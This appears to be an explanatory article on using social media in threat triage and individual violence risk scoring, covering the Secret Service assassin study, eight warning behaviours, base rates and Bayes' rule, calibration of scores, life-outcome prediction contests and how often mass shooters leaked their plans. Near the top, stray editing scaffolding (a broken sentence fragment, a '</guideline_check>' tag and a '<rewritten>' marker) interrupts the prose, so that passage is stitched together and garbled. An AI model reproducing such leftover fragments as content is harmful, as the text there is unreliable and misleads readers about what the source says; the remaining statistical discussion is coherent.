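# Social media in the triage of violent threats and in the scoring of individual risk

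## What threat assessment and risk scoring each try to do

Threat assessment means gathering facts about a person who has caused concern, in order to judge whether they are moving towards an attack and what would stop it. Police units, schools, universities and employers practise it. Risk scoring assigns a named individual a number or category meant to indicate how likely they are to commit violence within a given period. Both can draw on social media, because some people who plan attacks write about them online first.

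Suppose a pupil sends a teacher a screenshot of this post: "Laughed at again. Friday the whole third floor learns my name." The account doesn't show a real name. The teacher might ask whether someone should look into the post today, and also how likely its author is to kill.

text's absence of one, so none is needed.
- Triage no longer "decides" or "states" anything.
</guideline_check>

<rewritten>
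The school can judge how urgent the post is from very little information. The post mentions a day and a place, Friday is close, and a few phone calls may establish who wrote it. School Security Leadership's *How Schools Can Identify and Respond to Online Safety Concerns* (2026), a practical article for school staff, also starts by asking whether anyone is at risk and what the school needs to do now. It cautions that a screenshot can show what somebody posted without establishing who posted it. Sorting reports in this way is called triage, and it sets the order in which a trained person examines cases without estimating a probability. Some such order is needed because there are so many threats. The US Secret Service, which protects the president, counted 10,000 threat cases against government officials in 2026, 40% more than over the same period a year earlier, according to SAN's *The Secret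 Service has a new problem* (2026).

It is much harder to judge how likely the author is to kill, and the post alone is not enough to tell. The words could announce a shooting, a suicide, or a speech in a student election. Estimating the risk would require knowing how many people who wrote similar things in similar circumstances went on to kill, and over what period. The school can call a parent this afternoon without first estimating whether the risk is one in fifty or one in a million.

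### The violence in question

*Threat Assessment* (Fein, Vossekuil and Holden, 1995) uses "targeted violence" for situations in which an identifiable person poses a threat to a particular individual or group. The violence is targeted because the attacker picks the target beforehand. The target may be a building or an institution, and the people who die may not be the ones the attacker had in mind. Lina Alathari, who heads the Secret Service's National Threat Assessment Center, similarly defines targeted violence in ABC7 Chicago's *How Secret Service National Threat Assessment Center research helps prevent targeted violence* as a premeditated attack on an individual, a population or a location.

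Most homicides, such as those that result from a fight outside a bar or a robbery that goes wrong, involve little or no planning, so the killer rarely has anything to announce online beforehand. Almond, Zamany and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Warning Behaviors of Explicit Threateners* that threat assessment cannot work when a person gives no discernible sign in advance, and that it therefore applies only to planned violence.

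The two kinds of violence may also have different precursors. *Evaluating Risk for Targeted Violence in Schools* (Reddy, Borum and colleagues, 2001) cites research in which young people convicted of homicide were less likely to have a violent past than those convicted of assault. The research covered homicides in general, not school attacks, so the finding is only suggestive, but it gives a reason to doubt that a checklist based on ordinary delinquency would rank a future school attacker near the top.

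### From assassins to schools

Modern threat assessment grew out of a study of assassins. In 1992 the Secret Service began to examine every person known to have attacked, or come close to attacking, a prominent public figure in the United States since 1949. There were 83 of them, and 67 had acted alone. Fein and Vossekuil (2000), in *Protective Intelligence and Threat Assessment Investigations*, concluded that there is no profile of the assassin. They report that the 83 people ranged in age from 16 to 73, that almost half had attended college or graduate school, and that few had arrests for violent crime. About two-thirds seemed socially isolated, but so do many people who never hurt anyone.

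The 83 had behaved in similar ways. An attacker has to choose a target, find out where the target will be, get a weapon and get past any security. Most of the group had done several of these things, and other people could in principle have noticed.

A profile can miss an attacker such as Sara Jane Moore, who shot at President Ford in 1975. According to Reddy and colleagues, the most widely accepted profile at the time described a slightly built man between 20 and 40 who was born abroad, unemployed, a loner and deluded. Moore was a stocky woman in her mid-40s, born in the United States, who worked full-time as an accountant and had no history of delusions.

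The shootings at American schools in the late 1990s, above all at Columbine High School in 1999, created a demand for ways to identify the next attacker, and several of the same researchers applied their approach to schools. Profiling had been tried first. Reddy and colleagues point out that the FBI's profile of the school shooter was based on six shootings, when other research had found nearly 40 in twenty years. It included a lack of remorse after the shooting, which nobody can observe in advance. They argue that better data would not have fixed the method, because school attacks are so rare that most pupils who fit any profile will never commit one, and some attackers will not fit. Profiles also draw attention to the wrong facts. An administrator may worry about a pupil in a black trench coat, the garment associated with Columbine, and overlook one who has been asking friends where to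 get a gun.

In *Threat Assessment*, Borum, Fein and colleagues (1999) proposed asking whether a person's recent behaviour suggests movement along a path towards violence against a particular target. They treat violence as the outcome of a process shaped by the person, past stresses, the present situation and the target. The danger can therefore fall as well as rise, and lowering it is part of the assessor's job. Reddy and colleagues use this point to distinguish preventing violence from predicting it. Someone trying to prevent an attack can find a troubled pupil a counsellor or a mentor without first correctly predicting whether the pupil would attack.

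The approach has since spread widely. It is the standard proactive approach at American colleges and universities, according to *Behavioral Threat Assessment and Management at Institutions of Higher Education* (Babij, 2026), a joint study by the research organisation RAND and the Secret Service's centre.

### Making a threat and posing one

Fein, Vossekuil and Holden distinguished between making a threat and posing one. A person makes a threat by saying or writing it, and poses a threat when they are on the way to carrying out an attack. Some people who make threats also pose them, but many do not, and some people who pose a threat never make one. For example, a man who writes "I'll kill the lot of you" after a football match has made a threat but in all likelihood poses none, while a man who has bought a rifle and twice followed his former manager home poses a threat though he has written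 nothing.

The study of assassins gave the distinction its best-known support. None of the 43 people who carried out attacks had sent the target a direct threat, although about two-thirds of the whole group studied had said or written something that suggested they were considering an attack. Fein and Vossekuil acknowledge that a prompt response to threatening messages may have stopped some people who would otherwise have attacked. The finding is therefore a good reason to look beyond explicit threats, but not to ignore them. It also comes from attacks on public figures, whom the attacker seldom knows. Meloy and O'Toole (2011) note in *The Concept of Leakage in Threat Assessment* that direct threats predict violence better the more intimate the relationship between the two people.

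Leakage is Meloy and O'Toole's term for telling a third party about an intent to harm a target. Their definition covers conversations, diaries, blogs, tweets and online videos, whether or not the person meant to reveal the plan. Social media makes telling a third party a little harder to distinguish from telling the target, since a public post may reach both.

### Eight warning behaviours

Leakage is one of eight patterns that Meloy, Hoffmann and colleagues (2012) proposed as signs that the risk of targeted violence is rising. These patterns are recent and changeable, unlike conventional risk factors such as a criminal record. The online examples below are invented.

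| Warning behaviour | Meaning | How it could appear online |
|---|---|---|
| Pathway | Research, planning, preparation or carrying out of an attack | A user asks a local forum whether guards at a certain building check bags |
| Fixation | A growing, unhealthy preoccupation with a person or cause | An account that once covered many subjects now writes only, and ever more angrily, about one judge |
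| Identification | A "warrior mentality", or identifying with earlier attackers or as the agent of a cause | A user takes a past attacker's name and poses in combat gear |
| Novel aggression | A first act of violence, apparently unconnected with the plan, that may test the person's ability to do it | A user with no violent history posts a video of himself beating a stranger |
| Energy burst | More frequent or more varied activity related to the target | Posts about a workplace go from one a month to twenty a day |
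| Leakage | Telling a third party of an intent to harm the target | A pupil tells a group chat to stay at home on Friday |
| Last resort | Rising desperation, with violence presented as the only way left | A farewell post says that every other door has closed |
| Directly communicated threat | A threat sent to the target or to the police beforehand | A private message tells a councillor that she will die |

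Nearly every example has a possible innocent explanation. Someone who asks about bag checks, for instance, may just own a large rucksack. People who never become violent also show some of these behaviours, as Almond and colleagues found among 257 adults who reported having threatened someone. The list is therefore a guide to what an assessor should look for and ask about, and the number of behaviours present does not translate into a percentage risk.

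A Finnish case that Meloy and O'Toole describe shows how much still depends on the assessor. In September 2008 police interviewed Matti Saari, a 22-year-old student, about YouTube videos in which he fired a gun at a shooting range. His profile also referred to the Columbine attackers. Saari held a valid licence and had broken no law, so the police let him keep the weapon. The next day he killed ten people at his school. The videos had brought him to police attention in time, but the police misjudged the danger he posed.

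### Judgement and formulas

In structured professional judgement, an assessor combines the facts of a case by working through a fixed list of factors that research has linked to violence, then uses their own judgement to reach a decision instead of adding up points. With the list, assessors are less likely to overlook something important, and different assessors consider the same factors.

An actuarial method uses a formula to combine risk factors. A simple one might give two points for a previous assault and one point for being under 25. Its developers could apply it to a reference group of several thousand released prisoners and find that 30 of every 100 people with three points assaulted someone within two years. The next person with three points would then receive a risk score of 30%. That percentage describes the reference group, and it applies to the new person only to the extent that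 he resembles the people in it.

Borum and colleagues, founders of threat assessment, concede that statistical formulas do as well as clinical judgement or better across many kinds of decision. Formulas are also more consistent than people, because a formula applied correctly always gives the same answer to the same facts. Isabelle van der Vegt, Bennett Kleinberg and Paul Gill, writing for CREST, a British centre for research on security threats, describe showing one anonymous threatening letter to thirteen threat assessors with an average of 18 years' experience. The assessors differed greatly in the cues they noticed and the conclusions they drew. A review of 58 data sets that Borum and colleagues cite found formulas more accurate than human judges over periods of a year or more, but about equally accurate over shorter ones. This limits the advantage of formulas in triage and threat assessment,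 which mostly deal with periods of days and weeks.

A formula also needs a large reference group in which the outcome has happened often enough to study. Such groups exist for general violence. Borum and colleagues thought an adequate formula for targeted violence was unlikely ever to appear, mainly because the events are so rare. Reddy and colleagues also criticized the school-safety software of their day, some of which claimed to compare a pupil with thousands of known cases. There had not been thousands of school attacks, so the software must have been using other kinds of cases.

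In 2001 Reddy and colleagues were nearly as doubtful about structured judgement, because nobody had yet established which factors belonged on the list for school attacks. That objection is somewhat weaker now. Meloy and O'Toole present the eight warning behaviours as a way to turn threat assessment into structured professional judgement, and they describe the conclusion that someone poses a threat as a judgement of that type. Research can test whether the eight are the right items.

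### How to tell whether a method works

The same few measures recur in the evidence on all these methods, and one set of invented counts can illustrate them. Suppose others have reported 1,000 people as worrying, a method flags some of them, and researchers follow all 1,000 for a year to see who commits an assault.

| | Committed an assault | Did not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 80 | 90 | 170 |
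| Not flagged | 20 | 810 | 830 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

The base rate is the share of the population in which the outcome occurs over the period, here 100 in 1,000, or 10%. Sensitivity is the share of people who became violent whom the method flagged, here 80 of 100, or 80%. Specificity is the share of everyone else whom the method did not flag, here 810 of 900, or 90%. The positive predictive value is the share of flagged people who became violent, here 80 of 170, or 47%. More than half of the flags in this example are therefore wrong, even though specificity is 90%, which readers often mistake for the share of flags that are right.

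The likelihood ratio is how many times more common the flag is among the violent than among the rest. Here it is 80% divided by 10%, which is 8. Multiplying the odds before the flag by this ratio gives the odds after it. The odds that a person would commit an assault were 100 to 900, or 1 to 9, before the flag. After it they are 8 to 9, which is the same 47% as before. The same flag therefore implies a much lower probability of killing than of assault, because the starting odds of killing are far lower.

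Many methods produce a range of scores instead of a yes or no. Researchers commonly report the AUC (area under the curve) for these methods, which is the chance that the method ranks a randomly chosen violent person above a randomly chosen non-violent one. Random guessing would have an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect method would have an AUC of 1. The yes-or-no flag in the table has an AUC of 0.85, counting ties as half.

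A method is well calibrated if its stated probabilities match actual rates, so that about 20 in 100 people given a 20% risk become violent. A method can rank people well and still be badly calibrated. Multiplying all its probabilities by ten, for example, would make them wrong but leave the ranking, and so the AUC, unchanged. Poor calibration is tolerable in triage, which needs only a sensible order, but not in an individual risk score, whose purpose is to give a probability. A high AUC therefore supports using a method to sort cases, but is not by itself evidence that the method's stated probabilities are accurate.

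All of these measures require knowing how each case would have ended, which is often impossible in threat assessment. Meloy (2012) calls it the paradox of the field that nobody will ever know which of the people of concern would have attacked if no one had intervened. If a team flags a man and finds him treatment, and he harms nobody, he counts as a false alarm, even though the team may have prevented an attack.

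### Who argues for what

Most practitioners want triage followed by human assessment. The U.S. Department of Justice's *School Threats Prevention Resource Guide* covers triage and a fuller "360 assessment" separately. Van der Vegt, Kleinberg and Gill say software can support this process by condensing a long manifesto or an entire forum into a few measures, which an assessor then weighs along with all the other evidence.

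Developers of scoring tools, and some criminologists and psychologists, reply that human judgement is the weak part. People collect facts selectively and weigh them inconsistently, while a formula at least weighs them the same way each time. Others can also check an explicit score against what happened much more easily than they can check an assessor's private sense of alarm.

Civil liberties critics distrust both threat assessment and risk scoring. Reddy and colleagues report that by 2001 parents, students and officials were objecting that profiles and computer programs would brand pupils as dangerous and single out those who looked or behaved differently from the majority. The education secretary, Richard Riley, said that schools could not put student behaviour into a formula. Critics also object to assessment by human teams. According to VOA, *Behavioral Threat Assessment Units* (2024),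 the National Threat Assessment Center's guide for state and local police, encourages them to set up units that address seriously worrying behaviour even where nobody has broken a law. Practitioners see this as the purpose of prevention, but to critics it means that the police may take an interest in someone because of a lawful post, even if nobody scores it.

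## Why rare events defeat individual probabilities

Killing is so rare that even an accurate method of spotting future killers will mostly flag people who would never have killed anyone. The proportion of flags that are wrong depends on the base rate and the method's sensitivity and specificity, and simple counting can determine it.

### From the base rate to the chance that a flag is right

Suppose a method screens N people, and a share b of them will kill somebody within a year. The method's sensitivity is s and its specificity is c. It then flags N × b × s future killers, along with N × (1 − b) × (1 − c) people who will not kill. Dividing the first count by the second gives the odds that a flag is right, and N cancels out:

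odds after the flag = [b / (1 − b)] × [s / (1 − c)]

In the odds form of Bayes' rule, the odds after a flag equal the starting odds multiplied by the likelihood ratio. When the event is rare, the probability after a flag is roughly the base rate multiplied by the likelihood ratio.

Van der Vegt, Kleinberg and Gill imagine software that reads documents by 100 million authors, 0.01% of whom, or 10,000 people, will commit an attack. They make a deliberately generous assumption that the software correctly classifies 99% of the attackers and 99% of everyone else, which they consider far better than current research can offer. It flags 9,900 attackers, but also 1% of the other 99,990,000 authors, or 999,900 people. Slightly less than 1% of the people flagged are therefore attackers. The formula gives the same result, because odds of 1 to 9,999 multiplied by a likelihood ratio of 99 are 1 to 101.

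More realistic figures give a worse result. Suppose 5 in every 100,000 people kill someone each year, and a method for identifying them has a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 95% (a likelihood ratio of 16). Among 100,000 people, it would flag 4 of the 5 killers and about 5,000 others, so about 1 in 1,250 of the people flagged would be a killer. In a country of 340 million, it would flag about 17 million people.

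Five per 100,000 is now a little high for the United States. The FBI put the 2025 murder rate at 4.1 per 100,000 residents, down 18.5% from the year before (Axios, *FBI*, 2026). That ties with 1955 and 1956 for the lowest rate since the bureau's estimates began (FBI, *UCR Summary of Reported Crimes in the Nation 2025*). The rate counts victims, so it only roughly indicates the number of killers. With 4.1 killers per 100,000, about 1 flag in 1,500 would be correct. Most murders are unplanned, so the share of correct flags would be even lower for targeted violence.

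The base rate also changes over time. Michigan Public's *U.S. murder rate approaches a record low* (2026) puts the peak at 6.8 per 100,000 in 2021, based on a separate index of crime data. Murders fell a further 23% in the first half of 2026, according to preliminary FBI figures reported in Kiowa County Press' *Violent crime in US fell at record pace in 2025*. A score whose probabilities were correct in 2021 could have overstated the risk by about two-thirds in 2025, even if it ranked people as well as before.

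The likelihood ratio would have to be about 20,000 for half of all flags to be right at a rate of 5 killers per 100,000 people. With sensitivity still at 80%, the method could wrongly flag only 4 people in every 100,000, which is a specificity of 99.996%. Researchers would have to test about 75,000 harmless people without a single false flag to be 95% confident that the true rate of false alarms was below 4 in 100,000. Accuracy is not a useful measure here, because a program that flagged nobody would be correct for 99.995% of people.

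Combining signs of targeted violence would probably help less than multiplying their likelihood ratios suggests, because the signs are unlikely to be independent. Four signs with a ratio of 16 each would have a combined ratio of 65,536 if they were independent. But a man fixated on a judge is more likely than most people to write threats about her, whether or not he ever attacks her, so finding the threats after the fixation adds much less than a second factor of 16.

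### Scores from balanced samples

Some software reports a probability directly, such as 0.9. Whether this means a 90% chance of violence depends on the sample the developers used. Attackers are so rare that researchers usually can't rely on a random sample to include them. Instead, they combine writing by known attackers with comparison texts by other people, which is called a case-control design. If half the authors in the sample were violent, the software's scores apply to a population in which half the authors are violent.

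A score can be corrected with the same odds rule. Let q be the score, r the share of violent authors in the study sample, and b the base rate among the people whom the software will screen:

corrected probability = q(b/r) / [q(b/r) + (1 − q)(1 − b)/(1 − r)]

A score of 0.9 means odds of 9 to 1. The odds in a balanced sample start at 1 to 1, so the text's likelihood ratio is 9. If the real base rate is 1 in 10,000, the corrected odds are 9 to 9,999, and the probability is about 0.09%. The table shows the corrected probabilities for several scores from a balanced sample, at that base rate and at 27 in 10,000.

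| Score in the study | Corrected, base rate 1 in 10,000 | Corrected, base rate 27 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.01% | 0.27% |
| 0.9 | 0.09% | 2.4% |
| 0.99 | 1.0% | 21% |
| 0.999 | 9.1% | 73% |

The encouraging figures in the bottom row would be hard to confirm, because a study needs a great many texts to distinguish a true value of 0.999 from one of 0.99, and there are few attackers whose texts it could use.

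The formula works only if the scores were well calibrated in the study and the study's violent and non-violent authors resemble the people being screened. The second condition is harder to meet. If the comparison texts came from ordinary blogs, the software may have learned to distinguish rage from everyday chat. Many harmless people write in a rage, and they would get high scores too. The likelihood ratio among angry authors would then be lower than 9, and even the estimate of 0.09% would be too high.

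The correction does not change the order of the scores, so a developer can report an excellent AUC from a balanced sample even when the probabilities are wrong by a factor of a thousand. The psychiatrist Douglas Mossman makes a similar point about tools for assessing offenders in *From Group Data to Useful Probabilities* (2015). A tool may rank people equally well in two populations, yet the same score can correspond to different rates of violence because their base rates differ.

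### Screening people who have already been reported

Triage avoids part of this problem because it starts with people who have already worried a classmate, a colleague or a stranger online. That worry serves as a first test, and violence is much more common among the people it singles out than in the general population.

Suppose that 27 in every 10,000 reported people would go on to serious violence, a rate roughly in line with records of threats in Florida schools. The same method as before, with a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 95%, would flag about 22 of those 27 people and 499 of the other 9,973. About 1 flag in 24 would be right, compared with 1 in 1,250 when the method screened everybody. Part of the improvement comes from counting all serious violence instead of only killings, so the chance that a flagged person would kill is lower than 1 in 24.

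This is far too weak a basis for punishing anyone, since 23 of every 24 people punished would have done nothing violent. It may be enough to justify talking with the person or calling their family.

A person without a flag may still be dangerous. The method leaves 9,480 people unflagged, including about 5 of the 27 who are dangerous, or about 1 in 1,750. A team that uses the flags to decide whom to see first can still reach those five later, or sooner if a new report comes in, but it will miss them if it closes every unflagged case. Neither approach reaches attackers whom nobody reported.

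### How many false alarms are acceptable

Whether 1 in 24 is good enough depends on what happens to the person flagged. Let p be the probability that a flag is right, C the cost of acting against a harmless person, and B the benefit of acting on someone who would otherwise attack. Acting does more good than harm on average if p × B is greater than (1 − p) × C, which is the same as:

B / C > (1 − p) / p

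If 1 flag in 24 is correct, acting on every flag does more good than harm only when the benefit of acting on a correct flag is more than 23 times the harm of acting on a false one. If 1 in 1,250 is correct, the benefit has to be more than 1,249 times the harm.

A friendly talk with a school counsellor may take an hour of staff time and cause some embarrassment, but preventing a shooting is worth far more, so the talk passes easily. It passes even if talking prevents only one attack in ten. B is then a tenth of the harm of an attack, and that harm has to exceed 230 times the burden of a talk. A year in detention is much harder to justify, because to stop one violent person the authorities would have to lock up 23 others, each of whom would lose a year of freedom and perhaps a job or a place at school.

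A flag may therefore justify one response but not another, and a single cut-off for "dangerous" hides this. Such a cut-off can also spread false alarms unevenly across groups of people.

Harms are easy to underestimate when each one is small. A pupil who feels accused may stop confiding in adults, and friends who see how the school treated him may not report the next worrying post. Staff who handle hundreds of false alarms have less time for the real case. And if B is large enough, the inequality holds for almost any measure against almost anybody, including measures that most people think wrong to impose on the innocent whatever the benefit. The inequality is most useful for choosing among mild responses.

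### The dispute over groups and individuals

Some critics of actuarial methods object to individual probabilities even where violence is common and the data are good. They argue that we can learn almost nothing about one member of a group from the group's rate. Hart, Michie and Cooke (2007) asked in *Authors' reply* how precisely tools built on data from known groups can estimate an individual's risk, given that people use them for life-and-death decisions.

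Their main example was the Violence Risk Appraisal Guide, or VRAG, which sorts offenders into nine categories of rising risk. The statisticians Peter Imrey and Philip Dawid (2015) give the figures in *A Commentary on Statistical Assessment of Violence Recidivism Risk*. Of 608 violent offenders, 192 committed another violent act within a period of up to ten years. Of the 116 people in the fifth category, 35% reoffended. Hart and his colleagues calculated a 95% confidence interval of 27% to 44% for that group. Intervals calculated this way would contain the true rate in 95% of repeated samples. To get an interval for an individual, they put a sample size of one into the same formula. The interval widened to 3% to 91%, and they concluded that the results for individuals were "virtually meaningless".

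Imrey and Dawid reject the calculation. A sample of one person cannot have a 35% reoffending rate, because a person either reoffends or does not. The formula also estimates the group's rate whatever the sample size. A large enough sample can make the interval for that rate arbitrarily narrow. If 13,000 of 100,000 offenders reoffended, it would run from 12.8% to 13.2%.

Imrey and Dawid separate two ideas that the dispute had confused. Actuarial tools estimate individualized risk, which is the rate among people who share certain recorded features with the person, such as a VRAG category. Individual risk would belong to that person alone, and a single outcome per person cannot reveal it. For example, everyone in one population might have a 60% chance of reoffending, while in another 60% of people are certain to reoffend and the rest never will. If we draw two people at random from either population,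 the chance is 36% that both reoffend, 48% that one does, and 16% that neither does. Only observing the same people repeatedly would tell the two populations apart. Imrey and Dawid conclude that without such data no interval for a truly individual risk can be valid, however wide it is.

Critics of scoring could take this as partial support, since it means that nobody can know the risk peculiar to one person. Mossman replies that decisions seldom require knowing that risk. He imagines two sisters who bet on coins drawn from nine jars, each with a different share of pennies from the Denver mint. If 20% of a jar's pennies are from Denver, 20 cents is the fair price for a ticket that pays a dollar when the next penny is one of them. The sisters can set this price without being able to predict the next penny. Mossman gave the draws the same counts as the VRAG data. Similarly, a man of 50 who learns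 that half the people with his diagnosis die within five years has good reason to avoid an annuity that starts paying at 65, though he may well live to 90.

Imrey, Dawid and Mossman are right that, mathematically, group rates can inform a decision about one person. But their argument helps only where researchers have observed enough cases in the relevant population. The VRAG data included 192 people who became violent again. To observe 192 killers at a rate of 5 per 100,000 a year, researchers would have to follow about 3.8 million people for a year. Among reported people, whose rate of serious violence is 27 in 10,000, they would need to follow about 71,000 to observe 192 violent people, which is difficult but conceivable.

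Choosing a comparison group is also hard. Someone who posts a threat may be 17, a gun owner, recently expelled and a fan of an earlier attacker, and each group has a different rate of violence. Narrower groups resemble that person more closely but contain fewer people with known outcomes. Mossman accepts that the data behind a tool may not be relevant to the person being assessed. He also agrees with readers who object to confining people on the principles of rational betting, but regards their objection as moral or legal and unrelated to the width of confidence intervals.

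### How far people's lives can be predicted

The calculations so far assumed a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 95%. Research on much more common events gives some idea of how hard it is to predict what will happen to a particular person.

Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues organized the best-known test, the Fragile Families Challenge, and reported it in *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration* (2020). It used data from a study that had followed families since the birth of a child in a large American city around 2000. Teams received 12,942 variables on 4,242 families, covering birth to age 9, and tried to predict six outcomes at age 15, including school grades, eviction and a parent's loss of a job. They built their models with the outcomes for half the families, and the organizers kept back the rest to test the predictions.

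The organizers scored valid entries from 160 teams by R², which is 1 for perfect prediction and 0 for predictions no more accurate than giving every family the average. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) reports best scores of 0.23 for material hardship, 0.19 for grades and 0.03 for job loss. A simple model with four variables, three about the mother at the birth and one about the child's situation at 9, did nearly as well as the winners. The teams' predictions were closer to one another than to the actual outcomes. For eviction, job loss and job training, errors were large for families that experienced the event and small for the others. Models that gave nearly every family a low probability would produce that pattern, and a score for a rare act of violence is likely to fail in the same way.

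Later work on the same families has not produced better predictions. Cantrell, Anchuri and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Learning Models Trained on a Longitudinal Survey Dataset Poorly Predict Hundreds*, trained up to 15,160 models for each of 484 outcomes at age 15. The median R² was 0.03. For 31% of the outcomes, the chosen model did no better than predicting the average. The most predictable outcomes included height, weight and whether the child's parents were married. On the five outcomes also used in the Challenge, the results were similar to the winners'. However, Cantrell and colleagues used established methods and did not try newer ones such as TabPFN, a model pretrained to make predictions from tables of data.

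Newer models have been fairly tested on predicting births. *Births are difficult to predict even with rich survey and full-population register* (Sivak, Cantrell and colleagues, 2026) reports a contest to predict which Dutch residents aged 18 to 45 would have a child within three years. One set of entries used government register data, with 4 million people in the training set. The contest scored entries by F1, which combines sensitivity and positive predictive value in one number from 0 to 1. A language model and a transformer, both fine-tuned on life histories, scored 0.57, and a more traditional method based on decision trees scored 0.59. The decision-tree model, which did best, found 64% of the people who had a child, and 55% of the people it picked had one. About 15% of the people in the registers had a child in the period, so births were roughly a thousand times as common per year as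 killings are in the example above.

Chance explains only part of the shortfall. Sivak and colleagues simulated the luck involved in conception and pregnancy and estimated that the highest achievable F1 for the register data was between 0.88 and 0.96. Better data or methods might therefore close some of the gap, though adding more people helped little after the first 100,000. Asking people about their plans helped more. In a survey of only 1,382 people, a model that used only their stated intention to have children scored 0.64. The survey and register scores are not strictly comparable, because births were more common in the survey sample, but intentions clearly provided information that the other survey answers could not. Leakage is valuable to threat assessors for the same reason, although people who plan attacks often have a motive to hide their intentions.

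In *LifeSentence*, Liu, Xi and colleagues (2026) provide the best evidence that newer models can do more. They fine-tuned a language model on the lives of about 65,000 people in a German household survey, then used it to predict the next event in a person's life. It predicted the right type of event 61.6% of the time, compared with 58.2% for the best rival method, and got both the event and the person's age right 35.3% of the time, compared with 15.0%. When the next event was death, it was right in 29.8% of cases, nearly three times the rival's figure. This is an advance, especially in timing, but the model had to choose among 20 types of event when one of them was certain to come next, whereas a violence score has to predict whether a very rare event will happen at all.

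These studies are stronger evidence against long-range scores than against triage. The Fragile Families models predicted outcomes six years ahead, and Cantrell and colleagues expect better accuracy over weeks or months. The families' records also contained nothing like a post that names a place and a day.

### Ranking when the probabilities are poor

Defenders of scoring can accept most of these points and still argue that a ranking is worth having. Imrey and Dawid note that medicine has gained a great deal from predictions that are not very accurate for any single patient. A threat assessment team is in a similar position, because it can't see everyone at once.

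Of the 10,000 reported people, 27 are dangerous. If the team has time to see 520 people and picks them at random, it would see one or two of the 27. If it instead sees those flagged by the method with 80% sensitivity and 95% specificity, it would see about 22, even though 23 in 24 flags are wrong. This gain holds even if the software's stated probabilities are badly wrong, as long as it ranks people well by risk.

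R² is low for a rare event with almost any method, so the low R² scores in the prediction contests don't refute this argument. Applied to a whole population with 5 killers per 100,000, this same method would have an AUC of 0.875 and, with perfectly calibrated probabilities, an R² of about 0.0006. A method with an R² near zero therefore can't support confident statements about individuals, but it may still rank them usefully.

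The gain depends on the method still working among people who have already been reported, and the 95% figure was an assumption. To improve the order of the queue, a method has to find something that the person who made the report did not already know. Suppose the software mainly picks up threatening language. That may distinguish future attackers from the general public quite well, but threatening language is often the reason for the report, so many of the harmless people in the queue will have used it too. If specificity in the queue fell to 50%, the software would flag about 5,000 of the 10,000 people, and only 1 flag in 232 would be right. A team with time for 520 of those flagged would then see about two dangerous people instead of 22, which is hardly better than picking names at random.

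## Case studies of attackers: how often they revealed their plans

Of the 175 attackers in 171 mass public shootings studied in the United States between 1999 and 2024, 150 (85.7%) had told others of violent thoughts, intentions or plans beforehand. This figure, the best-documented recent one, comes from *Sharing Information to Stop Mass Shootings*, which Schildkraut, Martaindale and Greene-Colozzi (2026) wrote for the Rockefeller Institute of Government, a policy research institute in New York State.

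That figure is high partly because of how the team chose its cases. The team found 370 shootings, with 378 attackers, but kept only the 171 shootings in which it could identify warning behaviours and communications before the attack. The figure would be the sensitivity of leakage as a warning sign, slightly above the 80% assumed in the earlier examples, only if it held for all attackers. If none of the 203 attackers left out had leaked, the rate for all 378 would be 40%. Some of them probably did leak without leaving a record, so 40% is a minimum and the true rate could be much higher.

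The team sent more than 280 requests for public records to police forces and courts, and collected nearly 155,000 pages, most of them official documents. Even so, it is very hard to establish that somebody never leaked. The team's *Pre-Attack Communications and Behaviors of Mass Public Shooters (PACB-MPS) Database Codebook* (2026) records each channel of leakage as either "yes" or "missing" for every attacker, never as "no". The 25 attackers not counted as leakers are those for whom the team found no evidence of leakage.

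### Online, in person or by text

Most of the known leakage happened in conversation. Schildkraut and colleagues found that 121 of the 175 attackers (69%) leaked verbally, a category that includes text messages. Fifty-five (31%) leaked in general online posts, and 29 (17%) in online messages to a particular person. Some attackers may be in both online groups, so between 55 and 84 (31% to 48%) leaked online. Software that scanned only general posts would have missed all the known leakage by 95 of the 150 leakers. The posts were also spread across platforms. Eighteen attackers leaked on Facebook, the most common of the named platforms, 12 on Instagram and 10 on YouTube.

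The online share is likely to be higher for recent attacks, since 19 of the 171 shootings took place before Facebook launched in 2004. It was much lower in an older sample. *Communication of Intent to Do Harm Preceding Mass Public Shootings* (Peterson, Erickson and colleagues, 2021) studied 170 people who carried out public shootings with at least four deaths between 1966 and 2019. Of these, 79 had leaked their plans, 52 of them in person and only 10 online. The overall rate changed little, from 43% before 1999 to 49% afterwards. The internet may have changed where attackers leak more than whether they do, although splitting the cases at 1999 is a crude test of that.

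Age made a bigger difference. In the same data, 18 of the 21 attackers aged 20 or under had leaked their plans, compared with 61 of the 149 older ones. Of the 13 who attacked schools below college level, 12 had leaked. Leakage is therefore more likely before a pupil attacks their school than before an employee attacks their workplace.

### Why the percentages differ

Studies of two other groups of attackers show how much the result depends on the sample and the definition. *Are the Deadliest Mass Shootings Preventable?* (Lankford, Adkins and Madfis, 2019) examines the 15 deadliest public mass shootings in the United States between March 1998 and February 2018. It compares the results with an FBI study of 63 "active shooters", people who open fire in public places, whatever the number of deaths. *Domestic Terrorism Offender-Level Database (DTOLD)* (McBride, Strayer and colleagues, 2025), from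 the non-profit research organisation CNA, compiles the life histories of 319 adults who carried out terrorist attacks in the United States between 2001 and 2020, excluding Islamist attackers.

| Study | Attackers | What counted as leakage | Share who leaked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lankford and colleagues | 15 deadliest US public mass shootings | Violent thoughts or intent | 87% |
| Lankford and colleagues | The same | Interest in mass killing | 80% |
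| Schildkraut and colleagues | 175 US mass shooters with identifiable warning signs | Violent thoughts, intentions or plans | 86% |
| McBride and colleagues | 319 US terrorism offenders | Broad: also symbols and obsessive interests | 60% |
| FBI, cited by Lankford and colleagues | 63 US active shooters | Violent thoughts or intent | 56% |
| Peterson and colleagues | 170 US mass shooters | Intent to do harm | 46% |
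| McBride and colleagues | 319 US terrorism offenders | Narrow: warnings, threats, announcements and social media use related to the attack | 32% |

The two CNA figures describe the same people, so they differ only because of the definitions used. The broad definition adds extremist symbols and a notable or obsessive interest in firearms, mass violence, vigilante groups or another extremist. Many people who own guns or follow extremist accounts would meet it. Even the narrow definition includes social media use during the attack, such as a livestream, which could not have warned anyone.

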